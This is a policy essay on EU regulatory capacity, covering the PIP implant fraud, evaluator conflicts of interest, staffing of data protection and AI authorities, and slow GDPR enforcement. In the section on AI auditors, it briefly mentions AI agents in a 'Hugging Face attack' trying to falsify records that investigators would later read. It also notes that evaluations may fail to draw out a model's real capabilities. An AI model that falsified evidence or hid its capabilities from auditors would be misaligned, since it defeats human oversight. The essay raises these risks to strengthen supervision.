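### The breast implants that passed inspection

Most riskier medical devices in the EU need a certificate from an assessor called a notified body, which the manufacturer chooses and pays. New medicines go through a public agency instead.

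Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. The French medicines and devices regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports that an unusual number of implants were rupturing.

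TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to a 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. It announced every visit in advance, and it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Elisabeth Schmitt, the patient who brought the case, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

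TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and PIP's founder went to prison for fraud. The Court held that the rules at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply.

The payment alone does not explain why the notified body missed the fraud, since one paid by the French state might also have missed it if it had checked only what the rules required. But a company that can choose its assessor has little reason to pick one that does more than the minimum, which gives an assessor that wants to keep its customers little reason to do more.

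An AI auditor can make the same mistake by relying on a company's description of its model. An auditor who runs tests still needs to know that the tested model is the one on sale, with the same safeguards and instructions. Unlike TÜV Rheinland, an AI auditor also has to consider that the system itself may falsify evidence. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to falsify the records that an investigator would later read.

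### What stricter rules did to the supply

After the scandal, the EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies and began to require unannounced visits. The stricter Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples. It also generally bars the same person from leading a manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row.

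Every notified body had to apply for approval again under the new law, and many dropped out or waited years for a decision. The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices before the reforms, but only about 20 had approval when the new law began to apply in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates under the new law, and notified bodies had issued 1,990. Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody considered dangerous, so in 2023 legislators extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

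Stricter rules probably did make the remaining assessors better, and part of the backlog came from manufacturers who applied late. Even so, the reform shows that demand for qualified assessors can grow much faster than supply, and that governments may then give the companies more time.

For AI, the supply of evaluators starts lower. The Omnibus is meant to speed up approvals by letting an organisation apply once to be approved as an assessor under both the AI Act and the law on products such as medical devices, and reuse documents from its earlier approval. This saves paperwork, but a body that knows how to assess an X-ray machine still needs people who can test the software that reads the images.

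### Buying a test and judging the answer

Even a large public laboratory buys some of its tests from outsiders. Contracts Finder (2025), a UK government register, lists a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for outside evaluations on behalf of the AI Security Institute between October 2024 and March 2025. The institute wanted to "massively increase" its number of tests for dangerous capabilities. It also paid about £64,000 for an outside review of its own methods (Find a Tender, *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*). Another contract for outside research and evaluations grew from £2.5 million to £5 million, according to Find a Tender.

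The institute has plenty of staff who can judge what they receive, but Malta's authority may have very few. Suppose it wants to know whether an AI assistant in a hospital recommends dangerous doses. Before hiring a tester, it has to decide which patients and medicines matter and how many errors would justify action. It then has to find one without ties to the provider and make sure the tester gets the version the hospital uses.

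Reading the result takes skill too. Suppose the tester reports no dangerous answers in 1,000 realistic conversations. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, which here is 3 in 1,000. If the hospital's staff ask 50,000 similar questions a year, they could receive up to 150 dangerous answers. An official who does not know this may report that the assistant is safe instead of asking for a larger test.

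A statistician, a software engineer and an inspector who knows the law could probably handle a purchase like this, with a doctor to help define what counts as a dangerous answer. None of them would need experience at a frontier laboratory. Authorities could also agree on a standard contract and list of questions, so that each would not have to write its own.

Evaluations of frontier models are hard to judge. If an evaluator reports that a model could not break into a practice network, the model may lack the skill, or the evaluator may not have done enough to get it to try. Whoever commissioned the evaluation needs someone who has run similar tests to tell which explanation is right. The AI Office needs such people even if contractors run all its experiments, but most national authorities do not.

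### Keeping evaluators honest

The most direct remedy for a conflict of interest is to make companies pay the regulator, which then chooses and pays the evaluator. Good evidence for this comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment they had run with the state's regulator on 473 plants. In the treatment group, the regulator assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

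The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much payment alone mattered. It also concerned a quantity that engineers can measure again with the same instrument, and repeating a measurement is rarely as simple for an AI model.

The EU has adopted only part of this approach. Under Article 75(1e), the Commission assigns the work, but the company pays the notified body directly. The AI Office can recover the costs of supervising systems only from companies that fail to comply, so it cannot fund routine testing this way. A levy on all providers of the most capable models, like the fees in medicines regulation, would provide steadier funding.

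Rotating evaluators limits how comfortable each can become with one customer. EU law already makes listed companies change their audit firm, normally after ten years at most. Ten years would cover many generations of frontier models, so the period for AI would have to be much shorter. But each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems, and only a few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks. Rotating among three of them might not change much, especially if all three hope to work for the same companies again.

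Liability would give evaluators a financial reason to be careful. The AI Act generally requires notified bodies to carry insurance, but the PIP case suggests that victims could wait a long time for compensation. The Court of Justice left compensation to national law, Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, and an appeal court in Paris did not hold TÜV Rheinland negligent until 2021. A small non-profit also could not pay for the damage from a serious AI accident. If the risk of being sued were high enough, it might stop offering evaluations, or qualify its reports so heavily that they were of little use.

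Repeat tests are cheaper and take effect sooner. If a regulator repeats a random share p of an evaluator's assessments, and k of them are false, the chance of picking at least one false assessment is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a tenth of assessments repeated, an evaluator that falsifies ten has about a 65% chance of being exposed, compared with 10% for one that falsifies a single assessment. Random checks therefore suit hiring tools and medical assistants, which evaluators may assess by the hundred. There are perhaps ten frontier models a year, so it would make more sense to repeat the most important tests on every one. A second contractor could do that, but if the two disagreed, the regulator would need its own experts to work out which to believe.

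## Do national regulators get the money and staff the law promises?

All four proposals leave national authorities with work that requires skilled staff. Many authorities may lack such staff today, so how well the proposals work depends heavily on whether the shortage is temporary.

National regulators may eventually get the money and staff the law promises. Governments expanded their data protection authorities after the GDPR took effect in 2018, and AI now gets more attention from politicians than privacy did then. A country that is behind schedule in 2026 might have a competent AI authority by 2030. On this view, the remedy is to press governments for money and give the authorities time.

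Sceptics can reply that data protection authorities still report shortages after years of growth. Their duties grow faster than their staff, private employers pay more, and the governments that set their budgets may not want them to be strong. If the sceptics are right, any plan that needs 27 well-staffed authorities will fail in some countries, and the smallest authorities will have to share specialists or leave the difficult tests to Brussels.

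### Two guarantees in similar words

The GDPR offers the best evidence because it already contains a promise very similar to the AI Act's. Article 52(4) of the GDPR requires each country to give its data protection authority the human, technical and financial resources "necessary for the effective performance of its tasks". Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires "adequate" resources of the same three kinds.

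| | GDPR, Article 52 | AI Act, Article 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | "Necessary" for effective work | "Adequate" for effective work |
| Skills the staff must have | Not listed | AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and other listed fields |
| Budget | Separate and public | No such rule |
| Choice of staff | The authority chooses its own | No such rule |
| Report to the Commission on resources | Not required | Every two years |
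| Minimum staff or budget | None | None |

The AI Act is more specific than the GDPR about skills. An authority with ten lawyers and no engineer could arguably satisfy the GDPR, but it would fall short of Article 70 of the AI Act. But unlike the AI Act, the GDPR protects the authority's budget and its freedom to hire. Since neither law sets a minimum, a government that cuts an authority's budget can always argue that what remains is enough.

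### What data protection authorities report

Between June 2022 and June 2023, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 70 interviews with staff of data protection authorities in all 27 member states. At most authorities, it spoke separately to the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and an official who dealt with complaints, investigations or sanctions. According to FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024), a large majority said a lack of money and staff was a major obstacle to doing everything the GDPR requires of them.

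Complaints take up much of data protection authorities' time. The GDPR obliges an authority to deal with every complaint, even a petty one, so many short-staffed authorities put complaints first and postpone other work. Some interviewees said their authority could not start investigations of its own. This would be a serious weakness in AI supervision, because people rarely complain about a fault they cannot see. A rejected job applicant, for example, does not know how the hiring tool ranked everyone else.

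Several interviewees also said they had trouble hiring people with the right legal and technical skills because private employers wanted them too. In some countries, authorities have to recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists, and then train those recruits on the job. Interviewees also found it hard to assess electronic evidence.

The people FRA interviewed stood to gain from larger budgets, and the agency did not compare budgets or caseloads. But it had found similar gaps in 2010 and 2014, before the GDPR applied, so the shortage is harder to dismiss as a problem of the law's early years. The EDPB (2023) also wrote that most of its members considered their resources insufficient and that these were not growing as fast as their duties. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024)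 repeats the authorities' view that a lack of resources and expertise limits their enforcement more than anything else. It bases this on FRA's interviews, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Growth that did not end the shortage

Most of these authorities have grown. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis' summary of the Commission's findings, *Commission Report on Six Years Application of GDPR* (2024), says that all but one reported a larger budget and that the increase exceeded 50% in 13 countries. France's authority had 199 employees in 2018 and 288 in 2023. Ireland's had about 110 at the end of 2018 and has since reported 220, according to PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities*.

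The authorities still differ greatly in size. The table combines figures from PPC Land, a trade publication, with Austrian figures from the privacy group noyb. The figures date from different years, and some are estimates.

| Country | Staff of data protection authorities | Inhabitants per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (federal and state authorities) | 1,094 | 76,000 |
| France | 288 | 240,000 |
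| Ireland | 220 | 25,000 |
| Spain | 189 | 260,000 |
| Belgium | about 90 | 130,000 |
| Austria | 53, plus 19 interns | 170,000, not counting interns |
| Portugal | 36 | 290,000 |

PPC Land has also published a lower figure for Ireland, 175, from a privacy lawyer's comparison on LinkedIn. On either figure, Ireland has by far the most staff for its population, but many of them oversee companies that serve the whole EU.

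For technical work, the absolute number of staff matters more than the ratio of staff to population. At Germany's ratio, Malta would have about seven employees, and at Portugal's it would have two. Seven people could hardly answer complaints, inspect companies, advise parliament and also test software. Small authorities told FRA that their size kept them from participating fully in the EDPB's work. In 2023, German authorities devoted the equivalent of 26 full-time employees to that work, about as many as Portugal's authority employed in total in 2024.

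An authority's budget can also grow more slowly than its workload. In Portugal, new investigations rose 84%, from 1,108 in 2020 to 2,037 in 2025. If the authority's budget had grown by 50% over the same period, it would still have had 18% less money for each new investigation.

The EDPB's own secretariat has had the same experience. In 2025 it had 47 staff, organised more than 500 meetings and helped defend the Board in 15 cases before the EU's courts, according to *Clarity in action*, the EDPB's annual report. The secretariat's head, Isabelle Vereecken, said that staffing no longer matched the work, although it had secured more posts for 2026. If she could go back to 2018, she would advise herself to "start bigger" when asking for staff, and new AI authorities could use the same advice.

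Staff totals also don't show how few people can examine software. In 2020, Brave, a browser company, found that only a handful of the 28 national authorities, which then included Britain's, had more than ten technology specialists. The larger authorities have hired more since, but FRA's interviewees described the same lack of technical skills in 2023.

More staff do not automatically lead to more enforcement, either. In 2022 Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, adopted 332 decisions imposing corrective measures, while the Netherlands, with more than ten times the population, adopted 17. National procedures and habits probably account for much of the difference, and a larger budget alone would not change them.

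### Austria's interns

In 2024 Austria's data protection authority had 53 employees and 19 administrative interns for 9 million people. It received 3,813 complaints that year, or 72 for each permanent employee, and imposed 62 fines. The authority used interns to make up for a shortage of permanent posts. Austrian budget rules count them as a material expense, and they have to leave after 12 months, so the authority has to keep training new ones.

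The government then cut the authority's budget for 2026. According to noyb's *Budget cuts paralyse Austrian DPA*, the authority announced that it could not replace most of the interns and would limit its comments on draft laws to exceptional cases. It would also open investigations on its own initiative only if someone outside the authority gave it sufficiently concrete grounds to suspect a serious breach.

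The second change is a real loss. According to the European Commission, Austria had opened 1,681 investigations on its own initiative up to 2023, more than any country except Germany and Hungary. An authority with the new policy would probably not run anything like the Dutch test of voting advice, which depended on staff actively looking for a problem.

noyb and another digital rights group, epicenter.works, asked the European Commission to act against Austria for breaking Article 52(4). They had filed the complaint by the end of October 2025, according to EDRi's *Budget cuts incapacitate Austrian DPA* (2025). The Commission can respond by opening infringement proceedings, but it does not have to.

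noyb is an interested party, since it regularly brings cases before the authority and wants them decided faster. Its claim that Austria is clearly breaking the law is also harder to prove than it sounds. Austria has more data protection staff per inhabitant than France or Spain, and the GDPR does not set a number that would settle the matter. What the authority has stopped doing is stronger evidence than its headcount, because Article 52(4) measures resources against the authority's tasks.

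Max Schrems, noyb's founder, argues that the authority would be a "cash cow" if it imposed proper fines, such as one against Google. Fines like that are a weak basis for a budget, because Ireland leads cross-border cases against Google and, by noyb's own calculation, which PPC Land cites, has collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies.

### Two fines in Portugal

In 2025, Portugal's authority carried out 244 inspections, twice as many as the year before, and opened 88 proceedings that could end in a fine. It imposed two fines, worth €47,000 in total.

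This does not mean 86 of the cases failed, since cases often end in a later year than they start. The authority also prefers to correct problems before punishing anyone. It issued 254 warnings and made security recommendations in every data breach case. Still, the authority blamed the low number of fines on a shortage of staff, particularly people who know how to run penalty proceedings.

The authority also blamed its paper-based proceedings. A company that wants to defend itself has to submit physical originals and duplicates, which the authority's staff then scan and send back. In September 2025 the authority sent parliament a draft law that would move these proceedings online. This might let the same staff finish more cases, which would ease part of the shortage without more hiring.

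A lack of money does not explain all of the staffing shortfall. The authority began 2025 with a budget of about €3.75 million and spent €2.57 million. PPC Land warns against reading too much into the authority's accumulated surpluses, because its regular spending depends on what parliament allocates. But spending less than 70% of the initial budget suggests that the authority could not hire fast enough.

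The authority hired 19 people during the year and lost 11, so its staff grew from 28 to 36. Those 11 departures equal about a third of the average workforce. Some of them may have been retirements, as more than half the staff are 50 or older. Whatever the reasons, an authority with such turnover would struggle to keep a small team of AI testers together. If it trained three testers and lost one a year, the whole team would change in about three years.

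### Many countries have no AI authority yet

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their national AI authorities. That September, Ireland announced that it had chosen about 15 bodies and was among the few countries fully ready to enforce the Act (Euronews, 2025). In March 2026, Marcelin found only eight countries on the European Commission's list of contact points. The list still had eight in April, and the Commission marked three as awaiting final adoption.

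The Future of Life Institute uses a stricter test. It counts a country as "clear" only if it has appointed both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, the body that approves outside assessors. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, it found that:

- nine countries had appointed both: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia
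- 12 had made partial progress, such as a draft law or one appointment, among them Germany, France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands
- six had appointed neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

Despite their size, Malta and Cyprus appointed their authorities before Germany and France did, perhaps because they had fewer ministries and regions to consult. But a government can appoint an authority by adding a line to a law, without hiring anyone.

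Even a "clear" country can have gaps. When the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes took effect in August 2026, Denmark's digital ministry was still choosing who would supervise them. A bill to settle the question had lapsed because of the March election, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Denmark's 2025 law on AI supervision apparently covers only part of the Act. Johan Busse, chair of the country's Data Ethics Council, said anyone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

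Austria was further behind. On 30 July the opposition Green party (Grüne, 2026) complained that the government had neither named an authority nor introduced a bill, and blamed a year of quarrels over who should be responsible. An opposition party has reason to put this harshly, but the June count also shows Austria without an authority.

According to the Commission's own list, not every country met the deadline, although *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, states that they all did. CMS's total includes many existing inspectorates for individual products and sectors, even the Greek recycling agency, that may one day have to deal with a product containing AI. The total is a good measure of how widely the Act spreads responsibility, but not of how many bodies are ready to use their powers.

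### Fifteen authorities, one shortage

Several countries plan to share the work among existing regulators. Ireland has 15 authorities, the Netherlands has proposed ten, and the Latvian government has suggested 12 to 14 in a report. This makes sense where the work requires knowledge of a sector.

Dividing the work among many authorities makes less sense for technical skills. If each of Latvia's authorities needed just two people who could test an AI system, the country would have to find between 24 and 28, and an authority could lose half its expertise if one of them took another job. Latvia could instead put five or six testers in one body and lend them to the others. The Act allows this because it lets each country organise its authorities according to its needs.

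Ireland planned to set up a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate its authorities. The office could house the shared testers if the government gives it posts for testers as well as coordinators.

In 2023, before the Act was law, the Dutch government gave its data protection authority €1 million to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, rising to €3.6 million a year from 2026. The larger sum has to cover research, coordination and public reports as well as testing, but it is about as much as the Portuguese authority's whole initial budget for 2025. The Dutch test of voting advice shows that such funding can produce useful evidence.

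### Who checks whether the resources are adequate

Under Article 70(6), governments had to send the European Commission their first report on the authorities' money and staff by 2 August 2025 and say whether these were adequate. Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's technology department, reminded them in a letter that June. The Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) contains the letter and sets out the form the replies should take.

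The form covers in detail which bodies a country has appointed, under what law and with what powers, but it has only one sentence on resources, which repeats the wording of the Act. It has no questions about how many posts an authority has, how many of them are technical or how many are vacant. A government could answer by listing the engineers it has hired or just by writing that its resources were satisfactory. A government that had not yet appointed an authority would have had nothing to report on.

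The reports go to the European AI Board, which can make recommendations, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the reports. The Commission could make them much more useful without changing the law by asking every country for the same few numbers and publishing the answers. The GDPR has no such reporting duty, so the AI Act's promise could turn out stronger in this respect.

The Commission can also take a country to court, and has warned that it may open infringement proceedings against governments that fail to appoint an AI authority. A case under another law suggests how long the Commission can take to start proceedings. Countries had until 30 December 2023 to name authorities for the EU's rules on products linked to deforestation. The Commission sent its first formal letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland in November 2026, nearly three years later, according to EUbusiness'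 *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). At the same pace, the first letters under the AI Act would go out in June 2028, half a year after the rules for hiring tools take effect.

The comparison with the deforestation rules may be too pessimistic, because legislators have repeatedly postponed those rules, which left little reason to hurry. But they have postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules as well. Proving that a country has no authority is also much easier than proving that its authority has too few engineers. Bulgaria and Greece, which appear in the deforestation case, had no AI authority in June either.

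### The gap in pay

Extra government money would not remove the competition for staff. The AI Office already struggles to compete with the pay at leading AI companies, and national authorities often have much less to spend. The Portuguese authority's total spending in 2025, including rent and computers, comes to about €80,000 per employee, and the whole amount would cover only two or three specialists on seven-figure pay.

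Most national authorities do not need to hire from frontier laboratories, though. The people who could test a hiring tool or a medical assistant work mainly for banks, hospitals, universities and ordinary software companies, where pay is closer to a regulator's. The gap is still large enough to matter. The EDPB wrote that its members' budgets cannot compete with the private sector's, and FRA recommended better pay to reduce staff turnover.

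A government could make a few posts more attractive without raising pay across the civil service. It could exempt specialists from the usual salary scales, as the UK did for its AI Security Institute, or hire them directly instead of through general recruitment competitions. Several countries could also share the cost of one well-paid expert. None of these measures is expensive, but each needs a government willing to treat some civil servants differently.

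### Will AI do better than privacy?

AI regulators may be better funded than data protection authorities were, because budgets follow political priority and AI arguably has more of it than data protection ever had. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act. In Poland, the lower house of parliament passed a bill in June 2026 to create a new commission. The break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents have also given governments a more vivid reason to pay for supervision than most privacy breaches did.

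So far, the priority has not produced much supervision. Ten months after the deadline, most governments had not finished appointing regulators to enforce the AI Act, which suggests that they did not care a great deal about enforcing it. Austria cut the budget of its existing digital regulator while it argued about a new one. According to the New York Times article that Uuk summarised, fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation throughout the EU.

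Political interest in AI can also weaken supervision. Many governments mainly want to attract AI companies and help their own firms use the technology. Hungary made its minister for enterprise development the supervisor, and Germany's draft law combines market surveillance with the promotion of innovation. Supervision and promotion are both legitimate aims, but a ministry that funds them from one budget may find it easier to pay for grants than for inspectors.

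The growth in France and Ireland shows that a shortage of money can be temporary. Data protection authorities got their largest new duties in 2018, and many governments increased their funding in response. National AI authorities may see a similar increase as December 2027 approaches and the high-risk rules give them more to do.

The shortage of specialists will probably last longer. FRA found staffing gaps in 2010, 2014 and 2024, and private demand for people who understand AI is much stronger now than in any of those years. The smallest countries are further limited by their populations, because even a generous government in Malta would not employ dozens of AI testers for half a million people. Such a country would benefit most from spending any extra money on a few people who could use tests and experts from elsewhere.

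Governments have to send their next reports on resources in August 2027, four months before the rules for hiring tools and credit scoring apply.

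## Why large cross-border privacy cases took years

A shortage of staff is one explanation for the slow progress of Europe's largest privacy cases. Another is the rule that puts one national authority in charge of each cross-border case. Critics also say that some authorities are reluctant to confront companies that employ thousands of people in their country.

How to avoid similar delays in AI regulation depends on which explanation is right. More money would help a regulator that is short of staff, and a central supervisor like the AI Office doesn't need a lead authority. But neither money nor central supervision would make a reluctant regulator act.

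### From a complaint to a final decision

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main establishment, known as the lead authority. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the main establishment as typically the place where the company has its central administration or takes key decisions about personal data. Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X have their main establishment in Ireland, and Amazon has its in Luxembourg.

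A large case can go through seven steps:

1. Someone complains, often to the authority in their own country. An authority can also open an inquiry without a complaint.
2. The authority that received the complaint passes it to the lead authority and remains the complainant's point of contact.
3. The lead authority investigates and hears the company.
4. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
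5. If the lead authority accepts the objections, it revises the draft. If it does not, it refers the dispute to the EDPB, the authorities' joint board.
6. The EDPB decides by a two-thirds majority, normally within one month, or two if the matter is complex. Its decision binds the authorities.
7. The lead authority adopts the final decision within a month, and the company can appeal to a court.

The GDPR sets deadlines for most of the steps the authorities take together, but not for the inquiry, which the lead authority runs alone. It requires only that a draft decision follow the inquiry "without delay".

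Other authorities can get around a slow lead authority in urgent cases by imposing temporary measures in their own countries for up to three months. Norway did this to Meta's behavioural advertising in July 2023, and that October the EDPB told Ireland to impose a ban throughout the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

### WhatsApp from 2018 to 2026

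The Irish inquiry into WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook (now Meta), went through nearly all of these steps. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, WhatsApp users and non-users complained to the Irish authority, the DPC, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026). That December, the DPC opened a general inquiry into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data.

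The DPC sent its draft decision to the other authorities in December 2020. The draft proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to Lewis Silkin's *Record €225 million fine imposed by DPC in WhatsApp transparency decision*. Eight authorities objected, and the DPC could not reach agreement with them. The Data Protection Commission's *Summary of Decision* (2022) records that it referred the dispute to the EDPB on 3 June 2021 and that the EDPB ruled on 28 July.

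The ruling required the DPC to raise the fine. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that one reason was that the EDPB wanted the calculation to include the turnover of WhatsApp's parent company. The DPC set the fine at €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed. This was about 0.3% of Facebook's 2020 revenue of about $86 billion, while the GDPR allows fines of up to 4%.

WhatsApp challenged the EDPB's ruling before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. In December 2022 the General Court dismissed the case without considering whether WhatsApp had broken the law. It thought the company could challenge only the DPC's final decision, in an Irish court. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice disagreed and sent the case back to the General Court. WhatsApp welcomed the judgment and called the EDPB an "unelected authority", according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp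 wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026).

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Irish inquiry and draft decision | December 2018 to December 2020 | 2 years |
| Objections and talks between authorities | December 2020 to June 2021 | about 6 months |
| EDPB ruling | 3 June to 28 July 2021 | 8 weeks |
| Final decision | announced on 2 September 2021 | 5 weeks |
| EU courts, on whether WhatsApp could sue the EDPB | 2021 to February 2026 | more than 4 years |

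Disagreement between the authorities took up about eight of the 33 months before the fine. The Irish inquiry took three times as long as the disagreement, and the EU courts took more than four years just to decide that they could hear the case.

### The Irish caseload

The DPC had received 2,189 cross-border complaints by the end of 2025 and was the lead authority for 1,927 of them. People had lodged two-thirds of these with an authority in another country. The DPC had closed 1,519, which left 408 open.

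The backlog grew in 2025, when the DPC received 315 complaints as lead authority and closed 208, even though it closed 43% more than the year before. It had dealt with 82% of all such complaints by the end of 2024, according to *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report* (2025), and 79% a year later. Most of the 208 cases ended in a settlement between the company and the person who complained, and only six ended in a formal decision.

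Large inquiries, which the DPC usually opens on its own initiative, take much longer. It finished four in 2025, and only one, into TikTok, was cross-border. It had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of the year, including inquiries into individual complaints. One goes back to 2018, when a person asked Meta for a copy of data that its ordinary download tools did not provide. The DPC sent the parties a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court in December.

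The one-stop shop works faster for ordinary cases. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* records 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures across the EEA in 2025, 572 of which led to final decisions.

Disputes between authorities are also rare overall. By January 2023 the EDPB had overruled a lead authority in six of more than 500 cross-border cases, according to The Irish Times (2023). But the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, counted only decisions that followed an investigation. It reported in *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) that the EDPB had overruled Ireland in 67% of them. ICCL had first published a figure of 75%, and corrected it after the EDPB reclassified one decision. Going from six out of eight to six out of nine would produce that change, so the percentage rests on very few cases, though they were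 among the most important in Europe.

### Critics of the Irish authority

In *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021), ICCL blamed the delays on Ireland's failure to produce draft decisions in major cases, but also said that authorities throughout Europe had too little money and too few technical investigators. Two years later, ICCL no longer thought funding was the main problem. By then, European authorities had a combined budget of €337.6 million, and Ireland's authority had the fifth-largest budget among them.

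The EDPB's rulings suggest that Ireland's DPC was reluctant to punish. Each time the EDPB overruled the DPC, it insisted on tougher measures, according to ICCL's *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023). The EDPB had overruled only one other country, once.

The privacy group noyb has fought the DPC over how much it investigates. In 2018 noyb filed complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for people in Austria, Belgium and Germany, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. The DPC eventually found that the companies had used data for behavioural advertising without a legal basis. But in December 2022 the EDPB ordered it to investigate further, into especially sensitive data such as information about health and political opinions.

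The DPC sued the EDPB, arguing that the EDPB had no power to order new investigations, and lost in January 2025. More than six years after the complaints, the two bodies were still disputing what the DPC had to investigate. noyb had also sued the DPC for allegedly leaving parts of its complaints uninvestigated, but withdrew the case the same month and agreed to contribute to the DPC's costs.

The DPC's main defence is its record of fines. In 2023 Helen Dixon, then its head, said it had concluded 17 large inquiries the year before and imposed two-thirds of all the fines in Europe, according to RTÉ. Ireland still accounts for more than half, with €4.04 billion of the €7.1 billion in fines imposed since 2018 and eight of the ten largest, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026).

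These sums show that Ireland punishes large companies, but they are weaker evidence that it is willing to. Ireland imposes the largest fines partly because the largest companies are there. Other authorities are also responsible for much of the total. The DPC imposed the record €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023 because the EDPB required a fine; the DPC's draft had proposed none. That fine and the increase in the WhatsApp case make up about a third of the Irish total.

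Ireland may have become less reluctant since then. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and the EDPB did not have to settle a dispute between authorities in either year. The EDPB sees this as progress in building consensus, according to McCann FitzGerald. Perhaps the DPC also learned from its defeats what the other authorities would accept. But the large inquiries have not become noticeably faster.

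### Delays without a foreign authority

Several Irish cases that involved no other country have been just as slow as the cross-border ones, which suggests that the one-stop shop did not cause most of the delay.

In October 2019 the DPC opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore, Ireland. Its investigators finished their final reports in March 2021, but the DPC did not issue a draft decision until December 2025. City of Dublin Education and Training Board, a public body, reported a data breach in November 2018 and received its fine in June 2025. The University of Limerick reported the first of 12 breaches in November 2018 and waited until December 2025 for a decision.

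In these cases the DPC did not have to consult foreign authorities or face a large technology company, so the delays must come from within the DPC or from Irish procedure. A shortage of staff or a decision to put the large international cases first could explain them. Irish inquiries also have many stages. The DPC may issue a statement of issues or an inquiry report, then a draft decision, and the organisation can respond before the final decision.

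Spain's record suggests that working methods also matter. By May 2021, Spain had sent other authorities 41 draft decisions in cross-border cases, with a smaller budget and fewer staff than Ireland, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*. But that count gives a complaint about a hotel chain's mailing list the same weight as an inquiry into Facebook, and Spain leads far fewer cases like the Facebook inquiry than Ireland does.

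### Amazon's fine in Luxembourg

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from complaints that La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, filed against several large technology companies at once in May 2018. The complaint against Amazon went to Luxembourg, and the one against LinkedIn went to Ireland. Both concerned whether the company had a valid legal basis for targeted advertising. The Amazon complaint was on behalf of about 10,000 people, according to Secure Privacy's *Amazon's €746M GDPR fine annulled in 2026 but legitimate interest still lost*.

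Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, took about three years to decide its case against Amazon. In July 2021 it fined the company €746 million, a record at the time, and ordered it to change its practices. Ireland's regulator took more than twice as long to fine LinkedIn, which it did in October 2024.

Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000 inhabitants, and Amazon is one of its largest private employers. The CNPD followed the same lead-authority rule as Ireland's regulator. A small authority can therefore act against a very large company within a few years, even one important to the national economy.

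But the CNPD had only one case of this size. Luxembourg's fines since 2018 total €746.56 million, according to DLA Piper, and all but a little over half a million of that was Amazon's. In 2025 the CNPD's fines ranged from €1,277 to €175,000, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026). Ireland's regulator, by contrast, had to divide its attention among most of the world's largest internet companies. The comparison suggests that the problem with the one-stop shop is more that the same authority leads nearly all the big cases than that each case has a single lead authority.

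PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746M GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator* reports that Amazon appealed the Luxembourg fine in October 2021, the first hearing took place in January 2024, and a lower court upheld the whole decision in March 2025. The Administrative Court, which hears appeals, annulled the fine on 12 March 2026.

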